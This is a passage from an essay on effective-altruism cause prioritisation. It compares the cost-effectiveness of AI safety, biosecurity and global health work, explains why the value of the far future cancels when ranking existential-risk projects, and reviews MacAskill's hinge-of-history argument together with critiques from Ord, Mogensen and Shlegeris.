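However, a project can pass an American cost-benefit test, and even be an excellent use of American public money, while saving far fewer people per dollar than malaria nets. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, pointed out that valuing a life at $10 million means valuing it at about 2,000 times what it costs GiveWell's charities to save one.

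Shulman and Thornley's package may be an example. Cutting the chance that five billion people die by 0.1 percentage points would save an expected five million lives worldwide. If the package costs $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, about eighteen times GiveWell's cost per life saved. With their preferred figure of 0.5 points, it is $16,000, still more than three times GiveWell's cost. The AI portion could be much more cost-effective than the whole package, but they don't calculate it separately.

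Jones's baseline is worse on this measure. It assumes that extinction risk is 1% and that spending a full year's GDP would reduce it by a quarter. For the United States, that means spending about $28 trillion to save an expected 20 million people worldwide, or $1.4 million per person. Jones chose cautious inputs to see whether the spending would still pass the test, so this isn't really a forecast, but it shows that passing the test proves little.

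One Effective Altruism Forum commenter calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would pass an American cost-benefit test if it cost less than $16.5 trillion. To save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities, it would have to cost less than $234 billion, or about $360 billion if those charities spend $4,500 to save a life. The commenter guessed that the first percentage point might cost only $10 billion and the next over $100 billion. The world may well spend more than $100 billion on these risks over the coming decades anyway, so a new donor's money might fund only the more expensive reductions.

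The government test matters to someone considering a policy career. A person who helps get a $400 billion programme adopted contributes one career, and Congress would probably not have spent the money on malaria nets otherwise.

### Whether high risk makes longtermism unnecessary

In 2022, several people argued that advocates of work on existential risk should stop opening with philosophy. Nanda (2022), in *Post 45*, suggested opening instead with the claims that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within our lifetimes and that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda thought either claim was enough to justify asking someone to spend a career on the problem.

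Nanda worked on AI safety full time while doubting total utilitarianism and caring much less about distant generations than about people alive now. These views had "basically no important implications" for what Nanda did. Nanda estimated the AI risk at 10–20%, and people don't need a theory about future generations to object to even a 1% chance of everyone dying. They expect bridges and planes to be far safer than that. The claims about AI are already strange, and Nanda worried that each extra premise gives newcomers another reason to stop listening.

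This is sensible advice on how to introduce the subject, but weaker advice on choosing a cause, because a large risk is not necessarily one that an additional person can reduce. One reader objected that many people in the field doubt whether most alignment research lowers the risk at all. Nanda also accepted that someone could agree with both claims and still reasonably think global poverty or factory farming is a bigger problem.

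In *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, Lifland (2022) tried to make the missing comparison by estimating how much each kind of work costs per life saved among people alive today.

| Work | Cost per present life | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Animal welfare | $450 | Ten times as effective as GiveWell's charities, in human-life equivalents |
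| Pandemic risk | $1,000 | A published estimate implying $104,000, cut about a hundredfold |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of a war that kills five billion |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell |

AI ranks first, but Lifland regarded the figures as roughly equal because any of them could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. The AI figure relies on an old guess by 80,000 Hours about what $100 million a year would achieve, and Lifland had to guess that this meant thirty years of spending. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion would reduce the risk by one in 100,000 gives $12,500 per present life saved, nearly three times the cost for GiveWell's charities. So AI safety is either twelve times more cost-effective than global health or almost three times less, depending mainly on whether the risk is 10% or 0.1%.

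Nanda's argument is therefore strongest for people who think that the risk is high and that they can do something about it. Holden Karnofsky takes a similar position in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths*. He argues that risks from advanced AI are large and neglected enough to be worth working on even without enormous numbers of future people, but that the case would be less convincing if the risks were very small.

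Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, doubted that the two views would conflict in practice. He wrote that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, which GiveWell's charities could save for $30 million, but that anyone with $30 million could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. Lifland found this far from obvious. Alexander's break-even price is $3 billion per basis point of risk reduced, while a proposed fund for reducing existential risk was aiming for $100 million to $1 billion. The break-even price is only three times the upper end of that range, a difference well within the error of such estimates. Another commenter noted that the fund's range was what people hoped to pay and didn't show that projects existed at that price.

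Alexander replied that most people choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages won't compare cost-effectiveness. He is surely right, but he added that his own view depended on human extinction being "extra bad", worse than billions of deaths alone would make it. That view already includes a modest concern for the future, and Lifland thought people should say so when recruiting others to the work.

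### What a year of delay costs

Leaving out future generations also changes which kinds of AI safety work look good. Bostrom considers only existing people's interests and supposes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could cure ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching such a system immediately would then raise average remaining life expectancy above today's forty years as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%.

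Few people would accept odds like that, and Bostrom's fuller models often recommend waiting for safety research to lower the risk. The waits are usually short, from a few months to several years, because about 62 million people die every year. If a successful AI would prevent nearly all of those deaths, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which saves 80 million people in expectation, is worth a delay of about fifteen months. In 2003, when Bostrom counted all the people who could ever live, he estimated that the same cut was worth a delay of over ten million years.

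Alignment research that makes AI safer without slowing it down looks good on both counts. Campaigning for a pause of several decades is much harder to justify without V. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view.

The prospect of very long lives gives little reason to favour alignment over malaria nets, because a child saved by a net today could also live to benefit from life-extending medicine.

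### Where the future changes the answer

A fairly small weight on later generations, far below astronomical estimates of V, is enough to settle many of the close cases. Suppose preventing extinction is worth ten times as much as saving the eight billion people alive now. A career that lowers the risk by one in a hundred million then saves the equivalent of 800 lives, more than the 440 the engineer saves by donating. If preventing extinction is worth a hundred times as much, even the sceptic's two in a billion is equivalent to saving 1,600 lives. The commenter who priced a percentage point also thought that a weight of 10 to 100 would probably be needed to make existential risk the top priority.

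*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, a summary of work by Alexandrie and Eden, points out that malaria nets also affect how many people live in the future, because the children they save may have children of their own. If each generation's size is proportional to that of the one before, saving one person in eight billion makes all later generations larger by one part in eight billion. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in eight billion has the same expected effect on their size. V would then multiply the value of both options, and the choice would again depend on present lives. This doesn't happen if land, energy or some other limit determines how many people can live in later centuries, since an extra child today then adds little to the population a thousand years from now. The largest estimates of V assume such limits, because they count how many people planets and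 stars could support.

In the comparison between AI safety and animal welfare, V matters even if AI risk is high and tractable, because Lifland's estimates for the two are nearly the same. The animal welfare estimate also depends heavily on how much a chicken's suffering counts relative to a human life. Counting only beings alive today would remove most of the value of animal welfare work, because some farmed chickens live for only forty days, so reforms mainly help birds that haven't hatched yet. Someone who cares about those birds has already accepted that future beings matter, and would need a reason to leave out future people.

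V can therefore be a reason to switch from global health or animal welfare to existential risk, provided that the person's work lowers the risk. It is much less useful to someone who has already switched and is choosing between AI and pandemics. Lifland's figures for those two differ by less than a factor of three, and either could be wrong by far more than that.

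## Why a value shared by every option cannot rank the options

Lifland's estimates for AI and pandemics were close when only people alive today counted. Including future generations would not have changed the ratio between them, because both kinds of work protect the same future and a larger future raises the value of each by the same factor.

### Two options and one V

Suppose two careers do good only by lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe. One lowers it by Δ₁ and the other by Δ₂. If averting the catastrophe preserves a future worth V, the careers have expected values of VΔ₁ and VΔ₂, and the ratio between them is

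> VΔ₁ / VΔ₂ = Δ₁ / Δ₂

The value of the far future, V, cancels when we compare the two careers. Someone who comes to believe that the future is a thousand times larger than they had thought should also believe that both careers are a thousand times better, which leaves the careers' ranking and the ratio between their values unchanged.

V does affect how much the choice matters. If Δ₁ is three in ten million and Δ₂ is one in ten million, taking the worse career means 200,000 fewer lives in expectation when V is a trillion, and 200 million fewer when V is a thousand trillion. A larger V is therefore a reason to work harder to find out which Δ is larger, but it isn't evidence for either answer.

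Some researchers who compare these projects leave V out. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, compared AI safety with preparing for a global loss of electricity, which a solar storm or cyberattack might cause. They found the absolute value of the future too hard to quantify, so they expressed every loss as a percentage of it.

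The same point came up in the discussion of *Introducing Impact List*, a 2026 post about a website that ranks philanthropists by how many lives their donations save. A commenter from ALLFED, an organisation that plans how to feed people after a disaster, asked whether the site's longtermist calculation allowed for expansion into space, then added, "Not that it matters for ranking". That is correct when ranking donors who fund different kinds of existential-risk work against each other, but V still affects how they rank against people who pay for malaria nets.

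### Benefits that don't depend on V

Many projects do more than lower existential risk. Better masks and cleaner air would also save people in ordinary pandemics, the kind that kill many people without threatening humanity's long-term potential. If B stands for benefits of this sort, the value of an option is

> value = VΔ + B

The people alive today whom an existential catastrophe would kill belong with V rather than in B, because the expected number of them a project saves is proportional to Δ.

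Take some invented numbers. A career in alignment lowers the risk by three in ten million and has no other benefits. A career in technical biosecurity lowers it by one in ten million and also saves 5,000 people from ordinary pandemics. Alignment is better if

> 3V/10⁷ > V/10⁷ + 5,000

which is true when V is more than 25 billion lives.

| V, in lives | Alignment saves | Biosecurity saves | Ratio |
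|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 2,400 | 5,800 | 0.41 |
| 25 billion | 7,500 | 7,500 | 1 |
| 1 trillion | 300,000 | 105,000 | 2.86 |
| 10¹⁴ | 30 million | 10 million | 3.00 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 3.00 |

Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today should choose biosecurity, but alignment becomes the better choice if the future is worth more than about 25 billion lives. Nearly all longtermists value it at far more than this. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate, 10¹⁴ lives, is 4,000 times the threshold. Even on Thorstad's assumption of a permanent 20% risk per century, surviving this century is worth about 50 billion lives, twice the threshold. The choice therefore doesn't depend on whether humanity will settle the galaxy or create digital minds.

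Past the threshold, a larger V barely changes even the ratio, which approaches three but never exceeds it. Three is the ratio of the Δs, which were invented. If we swapped them, so that biosecurity lowered the risk by three in ten million and alignment by one in ten million, biosecurity would rank higher at every V.

The threshold for V is the difference between the Bs divided by the difference between the Δs, so when the Δs are close, small changes in them move it a lot. If alignment lowered the risk by 1.1 in ten million instead of three, V would have to exceed 500 billion lives to favour alignment. If alignment lowered it by 0.9 in ten million, no V would be large enough. Anyone who uses the size of the future to argue for alignment over biosecurity is assuming that alignment has the larger Δ, and that assumption is what needs defending.

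The formula also shows why V was so useful in the comparison with donating to GiveWell's charities. The engineer who donates saves 440 people but does little about existential risk, so nearly all of the value of donating is in B. A safety career that lowers the risk by one in a hundred million does more good than donating once V exceeds 44 billion lives.

### When V does not cancel

The value of the far future, V, cancels out of the comparison only if four conditions hold, and each can fail: the options protect the same future, the losses they prevent are equally permanent, they provide that protection at the same time, and the value of reducing a risk is proportional to the size of the reduction.

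If two projects lead to futures of different value, each needs its own V, and the ratio becomes V₁Δ₁/(V₂Δ₂). *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* gives a reason to think they might. It argues that preventing extinction obviously makes futures worth almost nothing less likely, but need not make astronomically valuable futures much more likely. For example, humanity might survive a pandemic and then have a fairly short and ordinary future. One can reply that every astronomically valuable future requires humanity to survive this century, so preventing extinction should make all of them somewhat more likely unless something else prevents them. But the size of the effect could still vary between projects, and alignment might also influence who shapes the future that follows.

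Reducing one risk does less to protect the future if another catastrophe might destroy it anyway. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics are independent threats, with Ord's probabilities of 10% and 3%. Lowering the AI risk by one basis point raises humanity's overall chance of survival by 0.97 basis points, and lowering the pandemic risk by one basis point raises it by 0.9, a trivial difference. But for someone who thinks the AI risk is 90%, lowering the pandemic risk by one basis point raises the chance of survival by only 0.1 basis points. To compare work on the two risks fairly, that person has to define Δ as the change in the overall probability of catastrophe.

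Catastrophes also differ in how much of the future they destroy. Denkenberger and colleagues used a 2018 poll of an effective altruism conference audience, who thought on average that a global loss of industry would reduce humanity's long-term potential by 16%. On that estimate, preventing such a loss would be worth 0.16V, about a sixth as much as preventing extinction. Multiplying each Δ by the share of the future that the catastrophe would destroy corrects for this difference, and V cancels again. This correction could matter for pandemics, because survivors may rebuild, whereas an AI that took control might keep it.

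Timing also complicates the comparison, because a project that takes thirty years to lower a risk does nothing to prevent a catastrophe before then, and the risk may be much larger or smaller by the time it finishes.

The last condition concerns how people treat small probabilities. For someone who maximises expected value, reducing existential risk by three in ten million is three times as good as reducing it by one in ten million. But someone who worries about fanaticism might ignore any chance of making a difference that is below one in a million. In the invented example, neither career's effect on existential risk would then count, and biosecurity would rank higher because of its 5,000 lives, however large V was.

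### Dollars per basis point

When the conditions hold, a funder choosing between projects only needs to know how much risk each one removes per dollar. People usually express this as the inverse, the number of dollars it takes to lower existential risk by one basis point. The illustrative career in Taylor's formula removes a fiftieth of a basis point. If it costs $100,000 a year for twenty years, that comes to $100 million per basis point.

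A unit of existential risk reduction needs a time period. Bostrom calculated that, with just over 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save more than a hundred million lives in expectation. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective altruism, objects that this reduction is very large if the risk in question is that of a catastrophe ever happening. If humanity could last for a billion years, or ten million centuries, then to have even that small a chance, one in a hundred million, of surviving them all, it would have to keep the risk in every century down to about two in a million. Lowering this century's risk by a basis point is much easier, so two prices for risk reduction are comparable only if they cover the same period.

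In November 2021, a forum user called Linch asked how much effective altruists should be willing to pay for a 0.01% (one basis point) reduction in existential risk. Linch was comfortable paying $100 million if the estimate of the reduction was solid, and leaned weakly against paying $1 billion. Several others reached similar figures by different methods. One respondent imagined the movement losing $2 billion, guessed that the risk of catastrophe would rise from 10% to 10.13%, and divided the loss by the increase to get $154 million per basis point. Another began with $50–100 million, but lowered the figure to $25–50 million because taking $100 million from existing longtermist work in return for one basis point seemed like a bad trade.

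*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) reviews such figures and includes two other answers that were far higher. A user called Khorton suggested $3.5 billion. NunoSempere's own answer at the time was at least $70 billion, nearly 3,000 times the lowest answer.

In September 2022, Linch warned that the original range was off-the-cuff and "very not robust", and that there were probably more reasons to raise it than to lower it. Linch worried that if people based large decisions or further research on the figures, others would mistake the repetition for independent support. This worry had some basis, since according to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa had worked backwards from Linch's range to estimate prices for "everything in EA".

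Linch's definition of an existential catastrophe also left some room for confusion. It covered any event that permanently left the future with less than half of its potential value. That includes extinction, but also events that lead to futures as bad as the best ones would be good. Preventing a catastrophe could therefore be worth anything from half to twice the future's potential value.

### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

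The answers varied so much partly because people were answering different questions. Willingness to pay, in the ordinary sense, is the most someone would give up for a basis point if there were no cheaper way to get it, and it depends on V. Cost-effectiveness is how much risk a project removes per dollar, which doesn't depend on V.

Khorton's answer is a willingness to pay. It is calculated like Alexander's break-even price of $3 billion, as the amount the best global health charities would need, at about $5,000 per life, to save as many people alive today as the reduction in risk would. NunoSempere also counted later generations and reached $70 billion by dividing the value of the present population by a discount rate of 5% a year. With ten billion people, $10,000 per person and a discount rate of 0.01%, the same formula gives $100 trillion. Choosing a lower discount rate raises the willingness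 to pay, but it doesn't change how much risk any project removes per dollar.

NunoSempere now thinks that confusing these questions has led people to overvalue longtermist projects, and uses headphones as an analogy. A good pair was worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in productivity and mental health, but paying that much would be foolish when excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, a donor who values a basis point at $20 billion shouldn't pay that much if another project will deliver one for $100 million. The $20 billion figure comes from Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and was reasonable for its original purpose, which was to ask whether work on existential risk could beat global health.

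A donor who has already decided to spend a fixed budget on existential risk needs a funding threshold, the most worth paying for each basis point of risk reduction. NunoSempere proposes two outer limits.

The lower limit is about $5.4 million per basis point of existential risk removed. NunoSempere assumed that donors concerned about existential risk had $3–15 billion in total and that the total risk was 7–30%. Spending all of that money to eliminate the risk would be an excellent result, so these donors should eagerly fund any project that removes as much risk per dollar.

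The upper limit is about $3 billion per basis point of risk reduction. It comes from imagining that 10–100 million people work for 5–50 years and bring the risk from 100% to zero. NunoSempere would reject a project that costs more than this, because at that rate even a large part of humanity couldn't solve the problem. Small donors don't have to use the same limit as a whole civilisation, as NunoSempere admits, but such a high price is still a sign of waste.

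Neither calculation uses V. The lower limit rises when donors have more money, because they can then fund less efficient projects. *Speedrun*, a quick study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities on growing food after a nuclear war, used a threshold of $500 million per basis point and a stricter one of $100 million. Although the size of the future had not changed, the organisation later added that these thresholds were probably out of date because the funding available to effective altruists had changed since the work was done in 2022.

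### Prices for particular projects

To estimate the cost of reducing existential risk through technical AI safety research, NunoSempere guessed that the whole field had lowered the risk by between 0.01% and 2%. Dividing the field's cost by that reduction gives between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of about $27 million. The calculation leaves out any harm the field has done, although NunoSempere, like one of Taylor's commenters, thinks the field's overall effect could be negative.

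In *Speedrun*, another Rethink Priorities study, Buhl (2023) estimated the cost-effectiveness of developing a cheap protective suit for severe pandemics. Buhl assumed that the project would cost $10–50 million and remove 0.5–5% of the existential risk from pandemics, the latter range based on the judgement of two people who work on biosecurity. The median estimate was also $27 million per basis point.

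| Work | Central estimate per basis point | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $27 million | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | NunoSempere |
| AI safety | $120 million | not given | *Introducing Impact List* |
| AI safety, after $3 billion of spending | $250 million | $20 million to $12.5 billion | Denkenberger and colleagues |
| Protective suits | $27 million | $1.8 million to $260 million | Buhl |
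| Tests of emergency food production | $260 million | $2.2 million to $2.7 billion | Rethink Priorities |

The matching medians are a coincidence and show very little. The three central estimates for AI safety differ by a factor of nine, and any of the ranges is wide enough to reverse the order. Buhl left out the cost of manufacturing and stockpiling the suits, which could make the true cost ten times higher. Buhl also deliberately left out the lives the suits would save in ordinary pandemics, which are B in the formula above.

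Even the choice of average matters. In NunoSempere's model, a million dollars spent on technical AI safety removes 0.136 basis points of risk on average, which works out to $7.4 million per basis point. But averaging the cost per basis point across the simulations gives $94 billion, because in a few of them the money removes almost no risk and the cost per basis point is enormous. Someone who maximises expected value should use the $7.4 million figure, because it is based on how much risk a given budget is expected to remove.

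Researchers can disagree just as widely about emergency food. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* reports about 84% confidence, in a model that draws partly on a survey of researchers, that the hundred-millionth dollar spent on such foods does more good than money spent on AI safety. Rethink Priorities made its own estimates of ALLFED's cost-effectiveness and found ALLFED's about a hundred times more optimistic. Denkenberger and colleagues, several of whom work at ALLFED, studied preparation for lost electricity. They were 88% confident that the thirty-millionth dollar of preparation would do more good than money spent on AI safety when they used inputs based largely on the conference poll and Denkenberger's own estimates, but about 50% confident when they used Sandberg's inputs.

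Some projects have no estimated cost per basis point of risk removed. Rethink Priorities estimated that a $100 million prize for solving problems in AI alignment might attract 175,000 hours of research, at about $570 an hour. Comparing the prize with protective suits also requires an estimate of how much risk an hour of research removes. In the same study, Rethink Priorities estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to 2022, so the prize would add about 6%. If the added hours were as useful as the earlier ones, and the earlier ones had lowered the risk by NunoSempere's 0.01% to 2%, the prize would cost between about $9 million and $1.8 billion per basis point.

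## What the hinge-of-history hypothesis says and whether it is true

Derek Parfit held for more than thirty years that people alive now have unusual power over the long-run future. In 1984 he called the next few centuries the most important in human history. In 2011 he wrote, "We live during the hinge of history," and said that if people acted wisely for the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. In a 2015 talk at Oxford he added that the observable universe fairly likely contains no other intelligent life, so people today may decide whether a galaxy-wide civilisation ever exists, and he stressed that they could ruin the chance.

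In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) found only one argument by Parfit for the claim, in the Oxford talk. Parfit argued that a disaster such as an asteroid strike could end a civilisation confined to one planet, so the danger will shrink once people live on several. MacAskill tried to make the claim precise and test it, and concluded that it was quite unlikely to be true.

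### Good done per unit spent

MacAskill measures the "influentialness" of a time by how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. He chose this definition because it bears on whether to try to do good now or pass the resources on to people who might use them better. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If it grows just one percentage point faster than the world economy, its share of that economy rises sevenfold. Because two centuries is a tiny part of a future that might last billions of years, this growth gives longtermists a presumptive reason to invest, unless spending now is unusually effective.

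Investment here includes saving money and, as MacAskill says in a footnote, using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists. Alignment research and pandemic defences therefore count as direct spending, while recruiting people to do either counts as investment.

Influence in this sense depends on what people know and on their circumstances. A hunter-gatherer might have had a chance to shape humanity's entire future without any way of knowing it. MacAskill would call that time pivotal but not influential, because nobody living then could have turned resources into large amounts of expected good. Similarly, a farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic can't reach most opportunities to protect the long-run future. MacAskill therefore states the hypothesis in terms of people, as the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number who will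 ever live. That could mean, for instance, being among the top million.

### Perils and lock-in

MacAskill knows of two worldviews that would support the hypothesis. One is that we live in the time of perils, a temporary period of high extinction risk. The largest estimates of V also depend on this view. On this view, the period began with nuclear weapons, and engineered pathogens may soon raise the risk further. MacAskill adds that the risk would make this century influential only if people could reduce it.

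The other worldview is value lock-in, the view that a technology will soon let the agents who control it fix their values for an extremely long time. Its best-known proponents, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, have superintelligence in mind. They think an AI that can improve itself might quickly surpass all of humanity. Its goals, or the goals of whoever controls it, would then determine what happens to every star within reach.

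Rulers have often tried and failed to make their values permanent, and MacAskill has explained why AI might make this possible. In *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"* (2025), an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes the US Constitution as a temporary lock-in. A small group of people in the eighteenth century made it very hard to amend, but they died, and later judges have changed how it applies. An AGI could hold an exact specification of someone's goals, keep many backups and use error correction to stop the goals from drifting. MacAskill thinks the rate at which such a lock-in decays could fall to essentially zero.

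If the lock-in view is right, the fate of the universe depends almost entirely on what happens within a few decades around now. MacAskill called this an astonishing claim.

### The odds against it

MacAskill's main argument begins with base rates. Before looking at any evidence about their own position, he thinks, people should reason as if they were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. The chance that a random Scot is one of the hundred funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million, and the same reasoning applies to influence. If people settle just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, a trillion trillion people could be still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then

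> 10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

or one in a million trillion. That is about as likely as dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only a hundred trillion people are to come, the chance is one in a hundred million.

A low starting probability, or prior, doesn't by itself rule out the hinge hypothesis. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet people rightly believe the order they see. But MacAskill also thinks the hypothesis is "fishy". If someone deals a whole pack in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled it. Similarly, when a chain of reasoning leads people to conclude that they are among the most influential people ever, the more likely explanation is a mistake in the reasoning.

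He suggests the mistake could arise because people notice the importance of events around them more easily than that of events centuries away, or because those who want the world to act on extinction risk have a motive to believe the risk is high. The feeling is also old. More than two thousand years ago, the philosopher Li Si urged a Chinese ruler to conquer his rivals because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

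A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about ten million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments for a hinge were informal, concerned future events and had received little scrutiny from outsiders. MacAskill couldn't see how they could be three million times as strong as the evidence from a trial that just reaches significance.

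His earlier forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), considered how often evidence for the hypothesis would be misleading. Suppose that people in one of the past hundred centuries would have had strong-seeming but misleading evidence that they lived at the hinge. Such evidence would then appear about 1% of the time when the hypothesis is false, so its Bayes factor is at most 100. That would raise a prior of one in 100,000 to only one in 1,000. MacAskill put his own credence at 0.1% to 1%, though he said the range felt "very made-up".

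He still supported longtermism. With so much at stake, he wrote, even a 0.1% chance of living at the hinge might be enough to make work on extinction risk better than work with short-term benefits. Longtermists certain that the hypothesis was false could still invest for a more influential time.

MacAskill also accepted that the present is unusual in ways that favour the hypothesis. Civilisation is small and lives on one planet, so a given sum of money is a relatively large share of the total and one person can communicate with almost everyone. The world economy grows by about 3.5% a year, which can't last. Even 2% growth would, after 10,000 years, produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Most important century*, on his blog Cold Takes, and thinks another acceleration, perhaps from AI, could within this century bring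 humanity close to the limits of what is possible.

If the future depends on a few critical inventions, a period of rapid invention is a likely time for one of them to appear. MacAskill objected that this argument only identifies a period of several thousand years. People deciding whether to act now or pass their resources on to later generations need to know how their own lifetimes compare with the next few centuries, which may be just as unusual.

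### Priors that leave room for extinction

Toby Ord replied in the comments on the 2019 post that its argument depended mostly on the prior, and that the prior was the wrong one. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, and an early occurrence of either prevents later ones. The chance that a century contains the decisive event should therefore decline over time.

Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. If an event hasn't occurred in n periods, and nothing else is known about its likelihood, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it occurs in the next one. Homo sapiens has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about one in 2,000. Ord preferred to measure history in lives. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so on that measure the next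 century counts as a twentieth of history so far, and the chance is about 5%. A variant of the rule that he liked better gives 2.5%.

MacAskill answered that the rule fails for similar questions. The first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person ever, even if billions more were on the way. And if three people knew they were the only ones who would ever exist, their chances of being the most influential would add up to three quarters, when they should add up to one. Ord said he would not use the rule for strength, only for cases where the size of the future population is unknown or where an event at one time rules out later ones. He objected that MacAskill's prior made extinction or lock-in next century almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. MacAskill agreed that earlier people should get more weight, but thought Ord gave them far too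 much.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill's chapter, Mogensen (2022) attributes the problem to how MacAskill states the claim. MacAskill's version includes the assumption that an astronomical number of people will live. Anyone who knew this version was true would also know that humanity won't go extinct soon, and would have no reason to work on preventing extinction. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that humanity's survival is in doubt.

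Mogensen's repair is to say that the expected number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a real chance of extinction. But this changes the prior. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions, including those alive now. If N is known, the chance of being among the million most influential is 1/N. If N is uncertain, the right prior is the average of 1/N over all the possibilities:

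> prior = E(1/N), and not 1/E(N)

The average of 1/N can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N, because vast futures greatly raise the average of N but add almost nothing to the average of 1/N, which depends mostly on short futures. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last, which would make N 7,700. This possibility alone adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, to the average of 1/N, however many people live in the other 90% of cases. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion.

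One in 77,000 is still small, but that is partly because of the arbitrary cut-off of a million people. If this generation is the last, it is the most influential from now on because nobody comes after it. So someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that ours is the last generation should start with at least a 10% probability that no later generation will be more influential than ours.

The prior largely determines how probable any evidence can make the hypothesis. The table shows the priors above updated by a Bayes factor of 3, typical of a good trial, and by one of 100, which counts as "decisive" evidence.

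| Starting point | Prior | After a factor of 3 | After a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 1 in a million |
| Mogensen, 10% chance that this generation is the last | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 770 |
| Ord, Laplace's rule counted in lives | 5% | 14% | 84% |

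The rows are not strictly comparable, as MacAskill pointed out to Ord. Ord's prior is for a decisive event this century, which might happen without anyone being able to influence it. Even so, one person ends up almost certain that the hypothesis is false, and another fairly confident that a decisive event is coming, from the same evidence. The base-rate argument can't settle the matter while people disagree this much about the prior.

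In *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* (Shlegeris, 2020), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris criticised MacAskill's 2019 post for assuming a 0.01% chance that civilisation would last a trillion years. If every century is equally dangerous, that requires an extinction risk of about one in a billion per century. Shlegeris thought people knew more about present risks than about whether humanity would last a trillion years. If they believe that nuclear war alone poses a 0.1% risk per century, and that this century is typical, they should conclude that humanity probably won't last more than a thousand centuries. MacAskill later changed how he stated the prior, and Shlegeris acknowledged that this objection no longer applied.

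His other main objection was that being early is the surprising part. If the future is vast, a random person is extraordinarily unlikely to be among the first hundred billion humans, as people alive now seem to be. Roughly a tenth of those hundred billion are alive today, so also being in the most influential century is only about ten times more surprising. Early people plausibly do have unusual influence, because a small population on one planet can die out, whereas no single disaster could reach settlers scattered across distant parts of space. Shlegeris concluded that people who refuse to believe they are exceptional should doubt that they are early, and suspect instead that the future is short or that they live in a simulation.

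He also noticed that the argument counts equally against saving for the distant future. If compound growth can turn modest savings into a vast fortune, early people are extraordinarily powerful. MacAskill's definition technically avoids this because it excludes investment, but a person who finds it fishy to be so powerful should find it fishy whether or not the power comes from investing.

### Whether influence keeps growing

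MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on a prior, is that if influence has grown because knowledge has grown, and knowledge will continue to grow, then people in later centuries should be more influential than we are. He imagines a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give away. This person believed that witches could summon storms and that piles of straw produced mice, regarded slavery as natural, and had no idea how long humanity might survive. MacAskill thinks we should prefer that such a person had passed the money on to us. The difference between 1970 and today is smaller, but in 1970 scientists had not yet described nuclear winter, and population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people, was not yet a serious field.

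Mogensen objects that the trend is in the wrong quantity. If the good people could do by spending directly had risen steadily throughout history, but the good they could do by investing had always equalled it, investing today would be no better than spending. The decision depends on the gap between the two, and MacAskill doesn't compare the gap in 1600 with the gap now.

Mogensen also doubts that anyone can say where spending ends and investing begins. MacAskill suggests that a person in 1600 might have done well to shape lasting values through religious institutions, and he appears to count this as direct spending, yet he counts recruiting altruists as investment. It is unclear how he would classify making existing altruists more powerful. The natural definition of investing as using resources for the sake of benefits in the distant future is too broad, because longtermists do nearly all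 their work for that reason. An alignment researcher and an engineer who builds pandemic defences would both be investors, leaving almost no direct spending to compare with investment.

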